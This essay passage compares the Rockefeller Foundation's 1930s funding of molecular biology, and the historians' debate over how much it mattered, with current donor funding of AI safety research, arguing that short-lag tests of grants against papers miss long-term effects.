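Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme in 1932. He funded biologists who used the tools of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he called this work "molecular biology". The structure of DNA followed in 1953. Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology over the next dozen years had received Rockefeller support.

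Historians disagree about how much credit the foundation deserves. Robert Kohler describes Weaver as an active manager who sought out researchers and helped bring physical instruments into biology. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that such accounts exaggerate the programme's role, and that it tended to favour established scientists and techniques over the most original ideas. For example, the foundation turned down a proposal for a new institute from a group around the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), considers the money highly influential but thinks it steered biology towards the control of life at the expense of other questions.

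The Nobel record can't settle the dispute, because the foundation supported so many leading laboratories that its grantees would probably have included future prizewinners even if its money made little difference. There is no comparison with similar applicants whom the foundation refused, and most AI safety grants lack one too.

Two decades passed between the start of Weaver's programme and the discovery of DNA's structure, far longer than the one or two years over which an analyst would normally compare grants with papers. A test with such a short lag can detect whether grants pay for more papers, but it will miss the effect of money that trains people or buys equipment for a much later discovery. Most of AI safety's money is too recent for such effects to have appeared.

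Like the Rockefeller Foundation in the 1930s, Coefficient Giving is large enough to influence what researchers in a young field study. But new methods can now spread through preprints within weeks, so a donor's influence on AI safety could appear sooner than the foundation's did. It could also be harder to separate from other influences, because AI companies pay for much of the research and control the most capable models.
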